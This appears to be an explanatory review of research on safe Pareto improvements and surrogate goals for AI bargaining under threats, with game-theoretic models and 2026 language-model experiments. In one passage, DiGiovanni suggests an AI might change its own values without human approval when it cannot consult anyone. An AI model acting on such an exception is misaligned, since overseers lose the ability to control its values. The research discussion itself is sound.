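Participation independence adds the condition $p_i = p_i^P$, where $p_i^P$ is the program agent $i$ would have chosen if the others had actually used their original programs. Foreknowledge independence adds the condition $p_i = p_i^F$, where $p_i^F$ is the program agent $i$ would have chosen if it had *believed* the others would use their original programs. DiGiovanni describes these definitions as provisional.

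The merchant who orders resistance to everyone behaves like the agent that demands 60%. The merchant and the bandit leader choose simultaneously, so the merchant would have given the same order if the leader had refused the SPI, and participation independence holds. But a merchant who had known that the bandits would come armed would have ordered the caravan to give in, so foreknowledge independence fails. Participation independence therefore permits the behaviour that Kovařík objects to. Foreknowledge independence rules it out and comes close to the promise that Shah wanted.

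The argument for participation independence is that accepting the SPI leaves a counterpart in no worse a bargaining position than refusing it. This is true of the bandits, who get −1 instead of −2, but they were getting 3 before merchants began to expect the SPI. The case for requiring foreknowledge independence is less settled. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider it important, and notes the advantage that an agent satisfying it will not raise its demands in the mistaken expectation that others will use SPIs. In a 2024 model with simultaneous commitments, DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that each agent prefers to use an SPI, using only participation independence and some assumptions about beliefs.

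Adopting the surrogate goal before setting any demands might help secure foreknowledge independence. An agent that already has the goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason not to invite them with inflated demands. An agent that sets its demands first has nothing at stake in those threats and lacks this reason. This supports Oesterheld's point about immediate self-modification. It also means that early mistakes could be harmful. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no humans to approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

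It remains unclear which bargaining decisions developers would have to leave to the successor with the surrogate goal, and whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. Verification is also an open problem. In the 2024 model, agents can check exactly how their counterparts would have behaved in other circumstances, but Kovařík doubts that bandits could do this. DiGiovanni asks whether it would be enough to give an AI a surrogate goal and delegate everything to it, since others could then inspect the goal instead of checking how the AI would have behaved.

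Oesterheld raises a related problem in the post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. As DiGiovanni explains it, an SPI guarantees only that the new game $\Gamma^s$ is at least as good as the original $\Gamma$, not that it is at least as good as some third game $\Gamma^*$ the principals could have chosen. In the Demand Game, for instance, a parliament might consider telling its commission to treat the quarrel as worth −1 instead of −3, hoping to make it bolder. Comparing $\Gamma^s$ with $\Gamma$ does not show why the parliament should prefer −3. One solution Oesterheld proposes is again to adopt the surrogate goal first and consider other commitments afterwards. Another approach, used in the 2024 model, is to look for SPIs that improve on any program the agents might have started with.

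Kovařík commented on the agenda that other research had always taken priority because there seemed to be no good way to make progress on SPIs. Kovařík asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help if researchers had already solved most of the agenda's problems. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important but was unsure what kind Kovařík wanted. The agenda does include a plan to find scenarios in which the difference between the two forms of independence matters, as well as tests of whether AI models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs later. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, gives more detail on how to run these tests.

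### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiments on surrogate goals in April 2026. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

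The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the older GPT-3.5. They first had to write a prompt that produced suitable behaviour without any surrogate goal. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made it trivial to treat both kinds of threat alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to ordinary ones.

The researchers then compared four ways of adding the goal. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and tell the model to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The third was the method with three separate prompts, an example of scaffolding (using code to run a model through several prompts). The fourth used the same three prompts, but with GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the one that rewrites a surrogate threat as an ordinary one.

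For each scenario, they sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. They compared its response to the surrogate threat after the change with its response to the ordinary threat before the change. Fine-tuning came closest to making these equal. The three-prompt method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-prompt method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked better when the training examples came from GPT-3.5 itself than when they came from the stronger GPT-4.

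Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method had no detectable effect on responses to ordinary threats, and little or none on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt was less reliable. It made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall. The researchers favour the three-prompt method overall, partly because it rarely led models to protect money outside threats.

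These experiments test the promise to answer both threats alike, although a model that became tougher towards both would also fail, even if it treated them alike. They do not test Shah's promise to respond as if only real threats existed, because no principal in the experiments chooses a model or writes its instructions while expecting conflict to be harmless. Those choices matter, since the researchers had to rewrite the ordinary prompt to make some models give in at all. A principal could rewrite it to make a model more stubborn, and the three-prompt method would then apply the same stubbornness to surrogate threats.

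### Do people already use SPIs?

Kovařík also considers an argument from experience. People can partly read each other's intentions, and contracts make some promises binding, so if SPIs work for AI systems, they should also work to some extent for people. Yet people do not seem to use SPIs.

One explanation is that people do use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without noticing. Two people may shout at each other instead of fighting, or fight without trying to kill each other, though this may be only because they fear the police. Kovařík is unsure whether to count the law as a way for a society to implement an SPI. DiGiovanni mentions two possible historical precedents, single combat and "counting coup" (in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy), but expects that they differ from SPIs in important ways.

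Explicit use is harder to find. Kovařík thinks that lawyers and politicians may use similar methods, but admits knowing little about either field. People may also avoid SPIs that involve blackmail because using them would mean admitting to something illegal or immoral. Shah thinks explicit use is rare because people and institutions find it hard to make credible commitments. Kovařík largely agrees, and gives the example of a head of state who threatens a suicidal war and is stubborn enough to start it. A coup might remove that leader first, so the leader's determination does not commit the country.

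Kovařík concludes that SPIs may "add up to normality", as a new description of informal methods that people already use, with similar benefits and limits. Kovařík puts this at 75% and calls the number a wild guess. Oesterheld found the phrase unclear and offered several possible meanings:

- **Human behaviour:** People have no reason to change how they act after learning about SPIs. Oesterheld thinks that Kovařík has not justified this.
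- **Game theory:** SPIs do not change the analysis of strategic situations. Kovařík rejects this as a claim about all situations and would not bet on it for most.
- **AI systems:** SPIs are irrelevant to dealings between AIs. Oesterheld considers this false, because simple and fairly plausible examples show otherwise, and Kovařík does not believe it either.
- **Human society:** SPIs will not transform society or bring peace to the Middle East. Kovařík believes this, and Oesterheld knows of nobody who claims otherwise.

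Kovařík is also inclined to think that people already use SPIs, or something equivalent, in most situations where they can, with possible exceptions such as the lawyers. This is the most substantial part of the guess, but it rests on a few everyday examples that Kovařík finds confusing. We can also infer little from it about AI systems, which Kovařík expects may be better than people at making credible commitments and showing each other how they will behave.

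Businesses may also have a legal reason to avoid SPIs. Price competition is a costly conflict for companies, but Kovařík points out that agreeing to avoid it would break antitrust law in most countries. Some conflicts between companies, such as negative advertising, may benefit nobody, but customers gain when sellers undercut each other. Kovařík therefore warns that companies could misuse SPIs, as they could other research on helping AI systems cooperate. An SPI only has to leave the players at least as well off, so a cartel could qualify even though its customers pay more.

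## Bargaining problems that remain after everyone accepts the idea

Even if assumption A_SF holds, so nobody becomes tougher because they expect harmless conflict, the players may disagree about which SPI to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and Kovařík illustrates it with a game called the "wingman dilemma".

### The wingman dilemma

Two friends are going out, and each wants to be the cool guy while the other plays the supporting role of wingman.

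| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Wingman | Cool guy |
|---|---|---|
| **Wingman** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Cool guy** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Kovařík regards this as a game of Chicken with a story that makes it more natural for the players to talk first. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that drivers in Chicken win admiration by accepting a grave risk, so the payoffs might change if the drivers coordinated. Unlike in ordinary Chicken, a clash here is no worse for either friend than giving way, since both outcomes give that friend 0.

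Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a type of SPI in which the principals replace a bad outcome with a lottery over other outcomes. The representatives play as though a clash were still worth 0, but if both choose "Cool guy", a lottery decides who gets the role. If Player 1 wins with probability $p$, the expected payoffs are $3p$ and $3(1-p)$. Neither is ever below 0, so every value of $p$ gives an SPI. But the friends now have 3 units to divide, and Player 1 wants $p$ to be high while Player 2 wants it to be low.

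Kovařík lets each player submit a program that demands a share of these units, $x$ for Player 1 and $y$ for Player 2. If $x + y \leq 1$, the programs choose at random among the lotteries that give both players at least what they demanded. Otherwise, both programs play "Cool guy" and both players get 0. This is essentially Nash's demand game, a standard model of bargaining in which two players name their shares simultaneously.

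Every exact split, with $x + y = 1$, is an equilibrium. A player who asks for more causes a clash and gets 0, and one who asks for less only adds lotteries that are worse for themselves. Both players demanding everything is also an equilibrium. Both then get 0, and neither can gain by switching alone, because the only demand compatible with the other's is for nothing. Two players who accept SPIs can therefore end up with the same payoff as they would without them.

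Kovařík solves this game by splitting the units equally. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise expect players to favour a symmetric SPI when the game is symmetric. Other games have no such obvious choice. For example, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a Demand Game with an extra unarmed option that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully if both sides choose it. Aliceland prefers the SPI that uses this option, and Bobbesia prefers the original one.

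Players may not know which SPI they prefer. One SPI might mainly improve on war, while another mainly improves on the other outcomes. To compare them, the players would need to know how likely each outcome is, and SPIs were supposed to make that information unnecessary.

### Outcomes that no SPI can improve

The players also have to bargain within whichever SPI they choose. Kovařík describes a game in which both players get 0 unless they pick the same option. The payoffs from matching lie on a quarter circle, so any option that is better for one player is worse for the other. On a circle of radius 5, one option could give (3, 4) and another (4, 3). An SPI cannot improve on either option for both players, so they must still settle on one.

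Oesterheld replies that the lottery method can at least remove the zero payoffs. If the players fail to match, they could toss a coin between (3, 4) and (4, 3), which gives each an expected payoff of 3.5. They would still bargain as though a mismatch gave them 0, but they would lose much less by failing to match.

Oesterheld also considers both bargaining problems limitations of SPIs, not objections to them, just as it is no objection to the smallpox vaccine that it doesn't cure cancer. Oesterheld accepts that choosing an SPI can be as hard as choosing an equilibrium in the original game. But in the games that inspired surrogate goals, any SPI that cannot be improved further makes one of the outcomes much better.

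A blackmail game from Kovařík's report supports this. If the target ignores a threat and the threatener carries it out with a real gun, the target gets −100 and the threatener gets −20. If the target gives in, the target gets −10 and the threatener gets 10. If the threatener makes no real threat and the target ignores the bluff, both can get 0. If the players can use lotteries, the outcomes that cannot be improved for both of them lie between (0, 0) and (−10, 10). The two sides could argue about which of these outcomes should replace the shooting, but any of them spares the target at least 90 of the 100 units of harm.

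Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can benefit without solving the selection problem by accepting whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. This works well in the blackmail game, but in the wingman dilemma the other side may demand all 3 units. The player then gains nothing, because giving way is no better than a clash. If the player is known to be this compliant, the other side also has a reason to demand everything.

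### When players do not know each other's payoffs

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs. Kovařík thinks that SPIs can handle hidden moves, because players who can make commitments can choose a complete plan in advance. Hidden preferences are harder to handle, because an agent can bind its future self but usually cannot make commitments for the agent it would have been with different preferences.

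Kovařík suggests using an outside device to propose an SPI, which each player can accept or refuse. Suppose a clash in the wingman dilemma is always worth 0 to Player 1. For Player 2, it is worth 0 with 90% probability and 2 with 10% probability, and only Player 2 knows which. If the device proposes an equal lottery, worth 1.5 to each player, Player 2 refuses only when a clash is worth 2, so both players accept 90% of the time. (Kovařík's report gives 50%, which does not match these odds.) If the device proposes a lottery worth 1 to Player 1 and 2 to Player 2, they always accept.

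The more acceptable proposal is worse for one of the players. If both types of Player 2 clash equally often, Player 1 averages 1.35 from a clash under the equal proposal and 1 under the unequal one, while Player 2 averages 1.55 under the equal proposal and 2 under the unequal one. The players will therefore disagree about which device to use, so they face the selection problem again.

Alternatively, both players could privately tell a trusted third party their preferences and let it choose an SPI that suits them. Kovařík expects players to find this attractive if A_SF holds. But if the third party offers more to players who say they mind conflict less, a Player 2 who gets 0 from a clash has a reason to report getting 2. The players could also bargain over the SPI directly, but then they must not let what they learn affect how they play afterwards. Keeping the two separate is easier if an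 agreement overrides the representatives' harmful actions, because the representatives need not know which SPI is in force.

If players meet repeatedly and A_SF does not hold, a player may also refuse an SPI that would benefit it now, to make others think it needs a better offer next time. Kovařík thinks this is quite likely and does not expect a simple way to prevent it.

### Threateners with hidden costs

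In Baumann's 2019 model, only the threatener knows what it would gain or lose by carrying out its threat. The target first decides whether to give the threatener $R$. If the target refuses, the threatener can back down or carry out the threat, in which case the target loses $T$ and the threatener gets a payoff of $\theta$. This payoff is usually negative, but it can be positive if, for example, the threatener gains a useful reputation.

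The threatener follows through when $\theta \geq 0$, so the target should refuse if

$$R > P(\theta \geq 0) \cdot T.$$

Suppose the threatener demands 10, the threatened harm is 100, and there is a 5% chance that the threatener will follow through. Refusing means an expected loss of 5, which is less than the 10 demanded. The target therefore refuses, and suffers the full harm 5% of the time.

Now give the target a surrogate goal. Let the threatener's payoff from following through be $\theta_O$ for a threat against the original goal and $\theta_S$ for a threat against the surrogate. The threatener chooses the surrogate if $\theta_S > \theta_O$. If it follows through with probability $p$, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

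$$p \cdot T \cdot P(\theta_S > \theta_O).$$

But a threatener with a cheaper threat can also bargain for a larger concession. Baumann estimates the size of this effect with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from reaching an agreement. The target's average loss is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \, E[\max(\theta_S - \theta_O, 0)],$$

where $\alpha$ measures the credibility of the threat on a scale from 0 to 1.

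In Baumann's example, $\theta_O$ and $\theta_S$ are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. $\theta_O$ has mean 0 and $\theta_S$ has mean $\mu$, so a higher $\mu$ makes the surrogate more attractive to threaten. Baumann's formulas give the following values.

| $\mu$ | Chance that the threatener chooses the surrogate | Average loss to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28α |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60α |
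| 2 | 92% | 1.03α |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50α |

The target loses something even when $\mu = 0$, because the threatener can pick whichever threat takes fewer resources. Raising $\mu$ from 0 to 2 is worthwhile if $pT$ is more than about 1.8α, but raising it from 2 to 3 is worthwhile only if $pT$ is more than about 7.8α. Baumann notes elsewhere that an infinitesimally small concession would be enough if the threatener had no private information. With private information, the target cannot have both a tiny loss and a high chance of diverting the threat. A surrogate goal may still be worth adopting if the threatened harm is very large, the case that most concerns its proponents.

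### Renegotiation

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution to the selection problem. It is the published version of the 2024 model that uses participation independence, which means demanding what one would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program. The players choose the best program given their beliefs about each other, but those beliefs may be wrong.

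In their main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The three possible times are worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to the two principals, and both get 0 if the assistants choose different times. If each principal is confident that the other side will yield, each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite time and no meeting takes place.

A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides used their default programs. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it; otherwise they keep the default outcome. Players have no reason to avoid such a program if they are certain that nobody will punish them for using it. But the programs still have to propose the same improvement, so the problem of selecting one remains.

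To deal with this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. For example, Player 1's program could accept (3, 1) and any outcome that is no better for either player. If Player 2's program also accepts (3, 1), Player 1 gets its favourite time. If Player 2's program accepts only (1, 3) and outcomes that are no better for either player, the programs can still agree on (1, 1).

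Each set can depend on the other player's program. Otherwise, a player who added (1, 1) as a fallback might get it even when the other player would have accepted an outcome that was better for the first.

The result is a minimum payoff for each player $i$:

$$\min_{a \in E} u_i(a),$$

where $E$ contains the efficient outcomes, those that cannot be improved for one player without harming another. In other words, each player gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome they like least. This is 1 in the scheduling example. It is also 1 in ordinary Chicken, where a crash costs each driver 9. In the blackmail game, the target is guaranteed −10 instead of risking −100. In the wingman dilemma, however, the guarantee is worth nothing, because the efficient outcomes include (3, 0) and (0, 3). The guarantee therefore helps most where conflict is much worse than surrender, as it usually is with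 threats.

The result depends on two main assumptions about beliefs. First, each player must be certain that a program which never renegotiates will treat a renegotiating program just as it would treat that program's default. Second, each player must be certain that if they add the fallback outcomes to the set they accept, the other side will either leave its own set unchanged or add only some of those same outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this second assumption plausible because the fallback gives the other side no more than it would have got anyway, or its guaranteed minimum if that is higher. A more generous offer might tempt the other side to stop accepting the player's favourite outcome.

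This reasoning is less convincing if players have private information, since a refusal could then be a signal. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that everyone knows the payoffs and can read the programs exactly, and leave other cases to later work. They also prove that no stronger guarantee of its kind is possible, because some beliefs lead players to get no more than the minimum. The guarantee also doesn't stop players from becoming more demanding. For example, two drivers who would both have swerved and got 3 each might instead hold out for 5 and get 1 each.

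### Token games

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) develops SPIs that do not require anyone to prove what a representative wants. The players first agree to settle their dispute with a token game, in which each privately writes down a move and both then reveal them. The agreement specifies what they must do in the real dispute for each combination of moves, so an outsider can check afterwards whether they complied.

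In one example, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can claim it by announcement or with its navy. The payoffs are (2, 2) if both make announcements and (−10, −10) if both send their navies. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the token game, a payoff of $v$ becomes $0.6v + 2$, so these payoffs become (3.2, 3.2), (−4, −4), and 5 and 2. To produce the payoff of (−4, −4), the countries must toss a coin between joint control and a real naval war. They cannot rule out war entirely because they play for their true payoffs, and the differences between those payoffs must stay in the same proportions as before.

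This requirement also limits where token games can help. In the wingman dilemma, (3, 0) and (0, 3) cannot be improved for both players, so the token game must leave them unchanged. That fixes the new values of 0 and 3 for each player, and since the new payoffs must be a straight-line function of the old ones, all the other payoffs stay the same too. The lottery described earlier avoids this problem only because the representatives treat it as worth 0.

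In a later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players pay each other as part of the agreement. This produced the Chicken example in which each driver loses 2 instead of 9 in a crash. Payments do not help in the wingman dilemma, but selling a bet to an outsider can. In ordinary Chicken, the drivers could sell a contract that pays 24 if both choose to dare. In that case, they would swerve in reality and pay the buyer 12 each, which leaves each with −9, as in a crash. If the buyer expects each driver to dare one time in six, the contract is worth 2/3, and the drivers share this price whatever happens. Before the sale, they must not be able to commit to daring more often, since that would raise the price.

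Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often different methods produce an SPI by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The first row of the table covers Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, in which principals change their representatives' goals.

| Method | No SPI | Only one player can gain | Both prefer the same SPI | Players prefer different SPIs |
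|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed goals** | 93.6% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| **Token games** | 91.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| **Token games with payments** | 53.7% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Payments make SPIs far more common, but most of the added ones benefit only one player. Payments also make the selection problem more common. When both players can gain, they prefer different SPIs in about 63% of games if payments are allowed, compared with 39% for plain token games and 3% for changed goals. These figures come from games with random payoffs, so they do not measure how often SPIs exist in real disputes or in games that involve threats. The comparison assumes that every outcome of the original game (after removing dominated strategies) is equally likely, and that players know how much each SPI is worth to the other.

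All the token-game results assume that players treat isomorphic games the same way, so they do not test A_SF. Token games do make one part of A_SF easier to satisfy, because the true payoffs keep their proportions and so a principal choosing how tough to be within the game has the same incentives as before. But the payoffs from decisions outside the game do not change with them, so someone who could earn a fixed income by staying away might now take part.

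### A fair policy instead of an SPI

One commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda thinks that well-designed agents could avoid the problem without SPIs. They would follow a policy that leads to a fair split if the other side responds sensibly and doesn't destroy everything if it doesn't. For example, an agent that considers half of a resource fair could accept a demand for two thirds of it with a probability just under three quarters. The other side would then get slightly less than half on average, so it would gain nothing by demanding more than half. On this view, it doesn't matter if others can commit first, because they have no reason to commit to threatening such an agent.

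DiGiovanni replies that the other side may have committed while expecting a different policy. A threatener who expected surrender might already be bound to demand two thirds, and slightly more than a quarter of such demands would end in conflict. The agenda also argues that even advanced AI systems might disagree about what is fair. An SPI could make the resulting conflicts less harmful without settling that disagreement, but the players would still have to choose an SPI.

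An agent could use both methods, but it might have to adjust the fair policy. Suppose an SPI raises the other side's payoff after a refusal from nothing to a quarter of the resource. If the agent still accepts demands for two thirds of the resource three quarters of the time, the other side averages about 56%, so it now gains by making the demand. The agent would have to accept fewer than 60% of such demands to prevent this. The adjustment is unnecessary if the SPI helps only the target, as when Alice burns $100 instead of spending it on advertisements that harm Bob.
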